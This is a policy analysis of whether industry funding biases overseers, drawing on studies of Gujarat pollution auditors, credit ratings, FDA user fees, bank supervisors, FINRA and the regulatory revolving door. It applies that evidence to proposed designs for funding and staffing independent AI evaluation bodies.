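AI companies could easily afford to fund a well-paid evaluation body. Critics fear that industry money would make its findings more lenient, but nobody seems to have tested this on AI evaluators. Many other industries pay for their own oversight, and researchers have looked for such leniency in pollution control, credit ratings, drug approval and banking. The evidence ranges from a randomised trial to a consultancy's count of suspect brokerages.

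### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and report to the state's pollution regulator. As safeguards, an audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates. But factories reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit that would cost around 40,000 rupees to do properly at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

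Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial of a different system, which they ran with the regulator. They took 473 factories in two industrial regions and chose about half of them at random. For those factories they changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
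- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

The colleges also rechecked a sample of factories under the old system and found that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit. The results were worse for soot and dust, where auditors reported 7% of readings above the limit and the colleges found 59%. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings, so the auditors were evidently making numbers up.

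Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some auditors still cheated, since a suspicious number of soot and dust readings remained just below the limit.

Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. The false reports therefore came largely from the way factories hired and paid auditors, rather than from a few dishonest firms. An AI evaluation body should not assume that recruiting honest people will protect it.

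Average pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with almost all of the improvement at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that the regulator reserves its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for the worst offenders. The size of the average fall is uncertain because it depends partly on a few extreme readings. When the researchers capped those, the estimate dropped to between 0.11 and 0.14.

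The four changes were introduced together, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. Spot checks would achieve little if factories could still reward lenient auditors with more work, and random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of an honest audit. There is some weaker evidence about individual changes. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, and audit firms that had recently had a reading rechecked became more accurate even at factories under the old system.

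The trial is also relevant to market-rate pay, because the flat fee was nearly twice what auditors usually earned. Duflo and colleagues doubt that the extra money alone would have changed much, since an auditor nobody checked could simply keep it. They cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. High salaries may help an AI evaluation body recruit, but this evidence gives little reason to expect that they will keep its staff honest.

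The researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves, so the trial did not test a levy, which would leave the auditors as a group dependent on the industry. In every market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired its auditor directly. They also warned that the colleges might begin to collude with auditors over a longer period.

The method would also be harder to apply to AI. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of factories, while AI has perhaps a dozen frontier developers and few evaluators able to test their models. Random assignment would make less difference with only three evaluators to choose from. The colleges could repeat a measurement with standard equipment and compare it with a legal limit. AI testing has no settled science, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, and evaluators often don't report how uncertain their results are. Two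 honest teams could disagree about whether a model is dangerous, so a mismatch would be weaker evidence of cheating.

Finally, Gujarat's regulator could act on what it learned, and in the year before the trial it had cut off utilities to about 10% of the factories. Honest reports from a body such as SAFA, which has announced no enforcement powers, might have less effect on the companies.

### Credit ratings

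A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. The company that issues a bond usually pays for the rating, and Nguyen and colleagues call this the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage-backed securities that later defaulted. The banks that assembled those securities had chosen and paid the agencies.

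The agencies originally sold their ratings to investors. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. In between, the two agencies rated many of the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P. To study how the payer affects ratings, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of bonds issued between 1971 and 1978.

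While investors paid S&P, it rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. Once issuers paid both agencies, the difference disappeared. A general improvement in companies' finances cannot explain this, because it would have affected Moody's ratings too. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds likely to earn it higher fees or bonds whose issuers had weaker credit and so more to gain from a good rating.

The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, as if S&P had moved one bond in five up by one category. Jiang and colleagues estimated in a summary of the study that this saved the issuer about a tenth of a percentage point in interest, or $51,000 a year in 1974. A bias this modest would have been hard to see in any single rating.

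S&P might have been too harsh before 1974, so its higher ratings afterwards were not necessarily wrong. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, offers evidence against this kind of innocent explanation. Companies that had been with a rating agency for longer had better ratings than otherwise similar companies, but they were no less likely to default. The advantage was larger for companies with more reason to press the agency or to influence what information it saw. Investors seem to have noticed, since they paid less for these companies' bonds than the ratings would suggest.

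The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends issuer-paid ratings, concluding that they give a stronger and less biased signal than ratings paid for by investors or sponsored by governments. It points out that even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 crisis, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. However, ratings can rank securities correctly and still all be too high. A correct ranking would not be enough for AI, because an evaluator also has to say whether a model is too dangerous to release.

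Credit rating agencies still have a conflict of interest when investors, rather than bond issuers, pay them. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher returns. Some investors must hold extra capital against low-rated bonds, so a generous rating lets them earn the higher return without holding that capital. An AI evaluator that took no industry money would still have a payer with its own interests. For example, a government that wants its country's companies to lead in AI may prefer a reassuring report.

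The history of credit ratings is most relevant to plans that let each developer hire its own evaluator and replace it for the next model, as in the draft bill that Anthropic took to Congress. It is less relevant to a single body funded by every developer, because no developer could switch to a rival. But like AI models, the mortgage securities of the 2000s were complicated products from a fairly small number of large firms, so a rating agency could lose a lot of business if one customer left.

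### Drug reviews and their deadlines

Taxpayers alone paid for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review new drugs until 1992, when Congress let the agency charge drug companies. In return, the agency accepted deadlines. It now has to decide on nine out of ten new drugs within about ten months, or six months for those that would significantly improve on existing treatments.

Fees have since become the main source of funding for this work. In fiscal year 2026, they provide $1.81 billion of the $2.50 billion budget for human drugs, or about 73%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026). They provide just over half of the whole agency's budget.

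The fees achieved their main purpose of paying for more reviewers and faster decisions. The median approval time fell from 29 months in 1987 to 17 months within two years of the new law, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review article for emergency doctors. Patients who needed an effective new drug therefore got it sooner. The share of reviewed drugs that won approval also rose, from 60% in the early 1990s to 80% by 2000. Reviewers may have become more lenient, but companies may also have submitted better applications.

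Research on the drawbacks has focused on the deadlines. In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, reported with Zucker and Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 14% of drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of other drugs. They counted a problem as severe if the drug left the market or received a "black box" warning, the agency's most serious kind.

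The FDA then found mistakes in the data, and the journal published a correction from Carpenter and a letter from Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist. Carpenter admitted missing four or five black box warnings but said the agency's own records had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 had severe problems, compared with 5% of the other 226. The correction therefore reduced the ratio from almost five to three.

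*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) returned to the question with more data. It first showed that the deadlines changed the FDA's behaviour. After the six-month deadline took effect, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, a peak that did not exist before the deadline.

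They then looked at 337 drugs approved under the deadlines. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a later black box warning were 3.3 times as high as for other drugs, and the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.9 times as high. Official safety alerts were also more common. Withdrawals are rare, so the withdrawal figure is probably less reliable than the one for black box warnings.

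The drugs were not randomly assigned to these groups. A drug with ambiguous evidence may take longer to review and also be more likely to cause harm, which would produce the same pattern without any rushing. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the novelty of the drug and the company's experience, which reduced this problem, but they could not rule out this explanation. They also accept that faster approvals might do enough good to outweigh the harm.

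Even if the deadlines caused harm, that harm may not have depended on fees. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays, even without a formal quota. The NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020) reports that the December surges alone account for about 20% of approvals. Drugs approved in these surges led to more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths than other drugs. Reviewers seem to make worse decisions when they hurry, regardless of who pays them.

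The drug companies that pay fees to the FDA also help negotiate how fast it works. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA and the industry agree on goals in private talks. Ziaks, Koda and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021*, studied the separate meetings that the agency must hold with the public. In the most recent completed round, 45 of the 54 participants whose links they checked (83%) had ties to the drug industry. The participants included many patient groups, and even the public side of the process was not very independent of the industry.

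A compulsory levy on AI companies could lead to a similar bargain, and the companies could ask for quick decisions each time the law came up for renewal. Hassabis's plan allows up to 30 days for testing before a release. If the levy's renewal depended on meeting that limit, evaluators would have a reason to finish on time even with some questions unanswered. Permanent funding, or a right to extend the deadline for a worrying model, would reduce this pressure.

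### Bank supervisors

Banks have paid for much of their own supervision for generations. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gets almost all its money from them, and American states usually charge the banks they supervise. Kisin and Manela (2014) studied how bank supervisors' funding relates to their incentives in a working paper, *Funding and Incentives of Regulators*. The worry is that a supervisor who wants to protect the budget will avoid upsetting the banks that contribute most to it.

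A comparison of state and federal bank supervisors gives indirect evidence. Many state banks have one of each, who take turns examining them on a schedule set by law. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare how the two kinds of supervisor rated the same bank under the same rules. The bank could not choose whose turn it was, so the comparison is much fairer than one between different banks.

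Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors, according to Seru's *Regulatory Capture in Banking and Consequences for Financial Market Regulation*. Seru and the three other economists who did the research attribute the gap to differences in the supervisors' institutional design and incentives.

Fees are one such difference. A state that loses a bank also loses its fees, while federal supervisors generally do not charge state banks for examinations. But states also have smaller budgets and more reason to worry about local jobs and lending, so the gap does not isolate the effect of fees. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the stricter federal supervisors, also gets its money from banks, through insurance premiums. It has to pay depositors when a bank fails, which gives it a strong reason to find problems early. No proposed AI evaluation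 body would have to pay for the damage if it passed a dangerous model.

American banks can also change supervisors by changing their charter. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide left the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency for the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for being less strict. Both agencies were funded by fees from the institutions they supervised, but the thrift office needed the business more. Washington Mutual alone provided over a tenth of the office's revenue. Washington Mutual collapsed in 2008, and in 2010 Congress voted to abolish the office.

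This history matters for proposals to let several AI evaluators compete. If developers could switch evaluators, each evaluator would have a reason to be slightly more lenient than the others, even if a government had authorised them all. The history matters less for a single national body, although a company might still threaten to release its models in another country first.

### FINRA's enforcement record

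Most of the industry-funded proposals are modelled on FINRA, but there is little evidence about how strict it is. Senator Warren's complaint that it favours the brokerages that fund it is an opinion, although an informed one. According to Kahn, whistleblowers have also accused FINRA of doing little about problem brokers at major firms such as JPMorgan Chase.

FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", which would warn investors away from them, but it labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities cases, analysed public records of customer complaints, regulatory problems and links to brokers from expelled firms. It found at least 13 brokerages that it thought deserved the label.

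Thirteen is a tiny share of the 3,200 firms that FINRA oversees, and SLCG's clients may benefit from criticism of the regulator. The finding also doesn't show that funding caused the delay. Firms that hire brokers from expelled rivals are unlikely to be among FINRA's largest payers, so FINRA would have had little financial reason to protect them. Caution about a new power or fear of legal challenges could explain the delay equally well.

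A better test would compare FINRA's treatment of similar offences at large and small firms, or compare FINRA with a taxpayer-funded regulator. The record shows that a supervised SRO can be slow to use its powers, but without such a comparison it doesn't show that industry money is the cause.

Nguyen and colleagues describe a subtler problem on FINRA's board. Public members hold the majority, but their interests can change, which may gradually move the board away from public priorities. An AI body with a majority of independent directors could have the same problem, particularly if some of them later invested in or advised AI companies.

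SLCG could challenge FINRA because complaints and disciplinary records are public. Outsiders would have much less evidence for judging an AI evaluator that went a year without finding any model too dangerous to release.

### Choosing, leaving and rechecking

The source of the money does not by itself explain the differences between these cases. It seems to matter more whether the payer chooses its examiner, whether the payer can leave, and whether anyone rechecks the examiner's work.

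| Case | Payer chooses its examiner? | Payer can leave? | Who rechecks the work? | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | Yes | Yes, for another auditor | Hardly anyone | 29% of readings falsely showed compliance |
| Gujarat, new system | No | No | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings | About 80% fewer false reports of compliance |
| Credit ratings | Yes | Yes, for another agency | Investors, mostly after the event | S&P's ratings rose by a fifth of a category |
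| FDA drug reviews | No | Only by giving up US sales | Safety monitoring after approval | More safety problems after approvals near deadlines |
| State bank supervisors | Partly, through its charter | Yes, by changing its charter | Federal supervisors, in turn | Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often |
| FINRA | No | Only by leaving the business | The SEC | No firm labelled "restricted" in the first year |

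The clearest evidence of biased findings comes from Gujarat's old system and credit ratings, where the payer could choose and replace its examiner. At the FDA and FINRA, where payers could do neither, the evidence is of haste or reluctance to act, and funding is only one possible cause. This supports the advocates' view that a levy is much safer than a fee each company negotiates with its own evaluator.

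Six cases are too few to show which feature matters most. The features also tend to occur together, and researchers have looked harder for bias in some industries than in others. Only the Gujarat trial deliberately changed the arrangements and compared the results with a control group, and it changed all three features at once.

By these criteria, the compulsory bodies that Hassabis and Thomas want would be most like FINRA, because developers could neither choose another examiner nor leave without giving up the American market. The system in Anthropic's draft bill would be closer to that of credit ratings. SAFA would start with some weaknesses of both, because its founders would choose its leaders and could stop paying, and no agency would have a duty to recheck its work.

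Rechecking may be the hardest of the three to provide for AI. When an overseer is too lenient with bonds or drugs, evidence eventually appears as bonds default or doctors report side effects. But an evaluator that wrongly concludes a model can't help make biological weapons might look right for years, until someone uses the model that way. To catch the mistake sooner, a second team would have to repeat a sample of the tests on the same model, with the same access and without depending on the first team for future work.

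## Movement of staff between AI companies and their evaluators

An evaluator who takes no industry money may still hope for a job at an AI company. Market-rate pay could affect the revolving door, the movement of staff between an industry and its overseers, in two opposite ways. Well-paid evaluators have less to gain from a company job, so they should be less tempted to please a future employer. But a body that pays market rates will recruit mainly from the companies, and its staff will arrive with friends there, a similar outlook and often a lot of company shares.

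Raising pay at evaluation bodies would probably only slightly reduce the financial incentive to leave for an AI company. Anthropic spends about $1.28 million a year on its average employee, including shares. An engineer at the US federal pay ceiling who moved there on average terms would gain nearly $1.1 million a year, and one earning $400,000 at an evaluation body would still gain about $880,000. Doubling the engineer's pay at the evaluation body would reduce the gain from moving by less than a fifth, because most of that gain comes in shares.

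FINRA's experience also suggests that higher pay does not stop staff from moving to industry. It pays its executives far more than the SEC does, yet financial firms recruit from both. Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, found that when a firm announced it had hired a former regulator, its share price rose by an average of 0.6% compared with its industry. Investors evidently valued these hires, but the price rise doesn't show whether this was for their knowledge or their influence.

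### Going easy or showing skill

Evaluators who plan to move to industry may go easy on a company to win its favour, or they may be tough on it to show their skill. Their choice probably depends on what they think employers want.

A study of SEC lawyers provides some evidence of the second motive. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (2014), deHaan, Koh and colleagues tracked 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases of false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of them later joined private law firms. The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive.

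The SEC lawyers who left for firms that often defended clients against the agency had been the toughest enforcers. For each extra case that the future employer had defended, damages were 28% higher, and criminal proceedings and charges against the chief executive were each about 7% more likely. There were also some signs that lawyers sought favour with future employers. For example, lawyers who left for these firms got weaker results on some measures if they had worked in Washington, close to senior SEC officials.

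However, the study covers only cases that the SEC had already filed. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, objected in *Dangerous Liaisons* that the study left out decisions to drop investigations or to exempt particular companies from rules. This is a serious gap for AI, because an evaluator's most important decision may be whether to report a worrying result.

*Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) measured how much enforcement regulators began and found more leniency. A US law bars senior federal employees from contacting their old agency on someone else's behalf for a year after they leave. SEC staff were exempt until 2013. When the law was extended to SEC lawyers above a certain salary, they became less useful to outside employers and increased their enforcement work. The prospect of an industry job had apparently made them more lenient.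 Both studies could be right if lawyers who wanted to leave were slow to start cases but fought hard once a case was public.

Credit analysts have a more direct conflict, because some of them join the firms they rate. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared these analysts' ratings with those of other agencies. Before changing jobs, the analysts inflated their ratings of their future employers but not of the other firms they covered. The inflated ratings had also become less informative, judging by market measures of the hiring firms' credit quality.

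Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, found that analysts at Moody's had career incentives both to rate accurately and to favour particular banks. She linked the careers of 245 analysts to 24,406 ratings of mortgage-backed and similar securities issued between 2000 and 2009. About 27% of the analysts moved to a prestigious investment bank, and those whose accuracy was one standard deviation above average were 78% more likely to do so. Generous ratings did not improve an analyst's prospects overall, but generosity towards a particular bank did improve the chance of a job there.

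In a 2017 draft, Kempf used this result to explain why studies of the revolving door disagree. Studies that find favouritism mostly look at people who dealt directly with their future employer, while studies that find extra effort mostly look at people who did not. Moody's analysts were almost four times as likely to join a bank whose products they were not rating as one whose products they were, so the incentive to be accurate was probably stronger than the incentive to favour a future employer.

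AI evaluators probably face worse incentives than credit rating analysts. An experienced evaluator may have tested models from most frontier developers, and so have dealt directly with nearly every likely employer. Accuracy is also harder to check in AI than in credit ratings. A company will remember which evaluators were easy to work with, but it may struggle to tell which ones were right about its models.

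Kempf's draft also contains a simple model with an awkward implication for market-rate pay. An analyst chooses a level of effort *e* so that

*C*′(*e*) = *p*′(*e*) × Δ*U*

where *C*′ is the cost of a little more effort, *p*′ is how much that effort raises the chance of a bank job, and Δ*U* is how much better off the analyst would be in that job. Higher pay at the rating agency reduces Δ*U*, which weakens the incentive to impress a future employer as well as the incentive to please one. An evaluation body that pays well would therefore need its own rewards for accuracy, such as the bonuses that Gujarat's auditors received in the second year of the trial.

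Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, studied about 34,000 online CVs of people who had worked for US bank regulators and found that more of them left for the private sector when enforcement was heavy. If regulators went easy on banks in return for jobs, fewer should have left at those times. Lucca and colleagues suggest that banks were hiring people who understood the rules, which could give regulators a reason to make rules complicated. In AI, the equivalent would be a testing regime so elaborate that companies had to hire former evaluators to get through it.

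Lucca and colleagues accept that this evidence is crude and could miss favours in individual cases. Their figures on how long people stayed are firmer. About 88% of those who joined a bank regulator in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64% of those who joined two decades later. Better-educated staff left sooner, and departures rose when the economy was doing well. AI evaluation bodies face similar conditions, as they are trying to keep highly educated staff during a major boom.

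### What recruits bring with them

Hiring from industry may be a bigger problem than losing staff to it. Many of the SEC accountants who review companies' financial statements used to work for the Big Four accounting firms, which audit most public companies. *Conflicted Regulators* (Kubic, Toynbee and Silva, 2024) covers the work histories of more than 250 SEC accountants and over 19,000 reviews. Some companies later corrected errors in their statements, so the researchers could check which accountants had missed them.

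*Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*, from the McCombs School of Business, reports that SEC review teams caught 32% of the errors when no member had worked for the company's auditor, and 16% to 19% when at least one had. The 2024 summary gives a smaller effect, with teams that had such a connection about 30% less likely to catch an error. The connected reviewers asked fewer questions and challenged companies' answers less. Toynbee suspects they did so unconsciously, in which case higher pay would not help.

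These accountants were only reviewing their former employers' clients. An engineer who left OpenAI for an evaluation body might have to test OpenAI's own model and question former colleagues about it, so the effect could be stronger in AI. However, deHaan and colleagues found no consistent difference between SEC lawyers who came from private law firms and those who didn't, though their sample for that comparison was much smaller.

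Refusing to hire people from industry would have its own cost, since, as Toynbee points out, they know where the risks are.

### Moves in AI so far

In April 2026 the US government chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to direct CAISI, but dropped him within days. It did so because the White House had realised that he used to work for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*, and Kahn gives the same reason. The Commerce Department was less specific. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that it picked someone else while Burns was going through the process of joining.

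The replacement, Chris Fall, came from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, and had run the Energy Department's science office. He had no such tie to an AI company.

It is unclear whether the White House feared that Burns would favour Anthropic or just disliked the company. In either case, the episode probably discouraged other candidates from giving up unvested company shares for a government job they could lose because of their previous employer.

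Several other prominent evaluators came from the companies. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR, and Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming AISI's chief scientist. Paul Christiano left OpenAI, founded a non-profit research group and became head of AI safety at the US centre. Elizabeth Kelly, the centre's first director, went the other way and joined Anthropic in 2025. Nobody seems to have published a count of moves among ordinary staff.

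The UK Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* lists 15 senior AISI appointments between April and October 2025, including the heads of testing and alignment. All were temporary, for 24 months. The Commission does not give previous employers, so it is unclear how many came from AI companies. Some may get permanent posts, but the rest will be looking for work within two years, and the companies they have been testing are obvious potential employers.

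Secondments, in which a company lends its staff, would create even closer ties. Nguyen and colleagues want frontier companies to lend engineers to help launch a new evaluation body, but only to build shared testing tools. Other institutions would run the evaluations, and money from outside the industry would pay for writing the standards. The restriction makes sense because a borrowed engineer expects to return to the company and probably still owns shares in it. Outsiders can also inspect a testing tool for bias more easily than a judgement about a dangerous model. Even so, the engineers would return to their companies knowing a lot about how the tests worked.

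### Selling or freezing shares

Share ownership is the easiest conflict of interest to measure. If an evaluator owns $2 million of a company's shares and an unfavorable report would cut the share price by 5%, publishing it would cost the evaluator $100,000. The evaluator also has a reason to be harsh on the company's rivals, so barring the evaluator from testing that company's models would not solve the problem.

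The simplest rule is to require recruits to sell their investments in AI companies. US federal employees generally may not work on matters that affect their own investments, and those who have to sell can often postpone the tax on their gains. Staff of a private body would not get that tax relief unless Congress extended it to them.

Shares are much harder to sell when the company is private, because they have no open market and the company usually controls when staff can sell and to whom. OpenAI was still preparing to list its shares in July 2026, according to Kahn. Anthropic listed in November, but staff usually can't sell for several months after a new listing. A strict rule could therefore exclude good candidates who are willing to sell but have no legal way to do it.

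Giving the shares away avoids the need for a buyer. Dustin Moskovitz, a major funder of AI safety work, transferred an Anthropic stake reportedly worth about $500 million to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. Few engineers could afford to give away shares that make up most of their savings.

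A body could instead let recruits place their shares with a trustee, who would sell them at the first opportunity. Until then, the recruits would still know what they owned and would gain if the price rose. Buying the shares at a fixed price would remove that financial interest, but if 50 recruits each held $2 million in shares, it would cost $100 million, nearly a year's budget for the 150-person body costed earlier. The buyer would have to be an independent fund, because otherwise the evaluation body would own part of the companies it tests.

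### Standing aside

Evaluators can also stand aside from cases that involve a former employer. This costs nothing in salary and should put off few candidates, but it removes people from the work they know best.

The SEC's chair, another commissioner and a co-director of enforcement all recused themselves from a settlement with JPMorgan Chase, according to POGO's *SEC Recusals Highlight Revolving Door Dangers*. The chair and the commissioner had both done legal work for the bank. The three remaining commissioners approved the settlement by two votes to one.

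Because there are so few frontier developers, an AI evaluation body would constantly have to recuse staff from evaluating their former employers. If it hired 150 technical staff in equal numbers from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, 50 of them would be unavailable whenever one of those companies submitted a model. The other 100 could do the work, but they might include nobody who understood that company's systems. One compromise would let former employees help design the tests and explain how the model works, while others ran the tests and wrote the conclusions. A director could not step aside as easily, because much of the job is making decisions about the largest developers.

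### Waiting periods

A waiting period can apply to people arriving or leaving. The SEC seems to avoid assigning newly hired accountants to their old firms' clients in the first year, when the chance of such an assignment is 3%, compared with 25% in the second. But the bias that Kubic and colleagues found is strongest for the first three to five years, so one year is too short. A five-year rule would suit a permanent workforce, but it would prevent an AISI recruit on a 24-month contract from ever testing a former employer's model.

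The US one-year rule for departing staff is quite narrow. It bars them from contacting their old agency, but lets them take a job at an AI company and give advice behind the scenes. It would hardly affect an evaluator who went to Anthropic to train models.

The rule applies only above a salary threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021, and many employees avoid crossing it. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found salaries clustered just below the threshold in 33 federal agencies. They estimate that 49% of staff in those agencies respond to the rule, giving up about $6,400 a year to stay exempt. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found that congressional staff did much the same after a similar rule in 2007. Market-rate pay would end this tactic, because nobody would turn down a $400,000 salary to avoid a one-year restriction. That pay would have to be basic salary, though, since bonuses and location supplements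 don't count towards the threshold.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues also estimate that extending the rule to two years would reduce leniency by 0.5% and the supply of recruits by 0.13%, while abolishing it would increase leniency by 1.7% and recruits by 0.2%. The effects are small partly because staff can stay below the threshold. A rule that banned AI evaluators from taking company jobs would probably deter many more recruits.

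Kempf prefers to ban analysts only from joining firms they have recently rated, because a broader ban would weaken their incentive to do good work. In AI, the narrower ban would restrict evaluators almost as much as the broader one, since a busy evaluator may have tested every major company's models within a year or two.

The body could make a ban more bearable by paying people while they wait. If 30 of its 150 staff left each year and each received $400,000 for a year's wait, the cost would be $12 million a year. But a private body in California, where METR is based, would need legislation to enforce the ban, because the state generally does not uphold agreements that stop people from taking a new job.

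A cheaper option is to recheck the work of people who leave, which would put off few honest recruits. US law has required credit rating agencies to carry out such reviews since 2010, when Congress also made them disclose when analysts moved to firms they had helped to rate. ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, notes that analysts' bias towards future employers appears in their last year before leaving, so the review would not have to go back far. An AI evaluation body could repeat the departing evaluator's most recent tests if the company still had to give it access to the model.

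### Making evaluation a career

The stable careers that Nguyen and colleagues recommend would also make company jobs less attractive to evaluators. Permanent posts, and promotion for people whose findings hold up, would give evaluators a reason to impress their own managers instead of a future employer. Recruits from industry would also have time to lose their bias.

This would probably deter fewer recruits than any ban, but it would take longer to work and require funding that lasts more than a few years. People who spent a decade away from the companies might also lose touch with how the newest models are built. The body would still have to hire some engineers straight from industry and keep them from evaluating their former employers' models for the first few years.

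## Ways to take industry money without giving industry control

Rules about shares and job moves address individual evaluators' conflicts of interest. An evaluation body that takes industry money also needs protection as an institution, because the companies that fund it may want a say in its budget, hiring and tests. Several designs would let companies fund the body without giving them a say in those decisions. US accounting has had one such design since 2002, and its recent trouble has come more from politicians than from the companies that fund it.

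### Separate money for separate jobs

In a plan written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, Nguyen and colleagues propose dividing the work among institutions with separate budgets. One would write the safety specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Another would build testing tools for all evaluators to share, and others would run the evaluations.

One option is to pay for the specifications only with money from outside the AI industry. Nguyen and colleagues want "no dollar generated by an AI company" to influence the standards those companies have to meet. Employing twenty specialists at METR's typical pay of about $400,000 would cost roughly $10 million a year with overheads, which a few foundations or a modest government grant could cover.

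Under the plan, industry money would fund tools that make results from different evaluators comparable. Companies could pay through an engineering body such as MLCommons, a consortium best known for benchmarks that compare the speed of AI hardware. RAND, a research institute with decades of experience in classified work, could do the evaluations with a civil rights group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

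This would largely stop companies from deciding what counts as dangerous, but they could still have some influence through the tools they fund. If they paid generously for software that measures hacking skill and neglected software that detects deception, evaluators would find hacking much easier to test than deception, whatever the specifications required. MLCommons would also need its own safeguards, because its members include large AI and chip companies.

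The plan is vaguer about who would pay for the evaluations, which are the most expensive part. Nguyen and colleagues write that industry can "fund and staff most of what is missing", so companies would probably pay for at least some evaluations. The main protection would then be the multi-year agreements that tie each company's money to model access, including access to its unreleased internal models.

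A company could still decline to renew, so in the last year of a five-year agreement the evaluator would face much the same pressure as one with annual funding. Staggering the agreements so that no two large companies were due to renew in the same year would reduce that pressure but not remove it.

The plan would also make ratings public, while companies would receive confidential findings and the government would keep the details of dangerous capabilities secret. A public rating makes it harder for a company to hide a bad result. Nguyen and colleagues also propose certifying a company's safety processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single model at one point in time. That leaves a company with less to gain from pressuring an evaluator just before a release, though evaluators can miss a dangerous model when the company's paperwork is good.

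### A clearinghouse between companies and evaluators

AI developers now either test their own models or choose the outsider who does. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a new federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors against minimum standards, fund them through fees from AI companies, and assign an auditor to each audit. Companies would pay for audits without choosing the auditor, much as factories did in the Gujarat trial.

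The design might also increase the number of evaluators, which higher salaries alone would not do. A new testing firm could get work by meeting the standards, without first winning over Google or OpenAI.

The clearinghouse's main weakness is that its fees are opt-in. A company that expected a bad result could stay out unless customers or governments required an accredited audit. The clearinghouse would also have an incentive to favor lenient auditors, since its income would depend on how many companies joined, and more might join if its auditors were known to be lenient. A compulsory fee would solve both problems.

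Political influence is another risk. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Trump v. Slaughter*, have made federal agencies more partisan, so it wants government to oversee private auditors rather than replace them. But a federal clearinghouse could still assign the harshest auditor to a company the White House disliked. Assigning auditors at random would prevent that.

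Accreditation also has commercial supporters. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) criticised a White House AI deal for leaving open who audits the auditors. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from a rule that required it.

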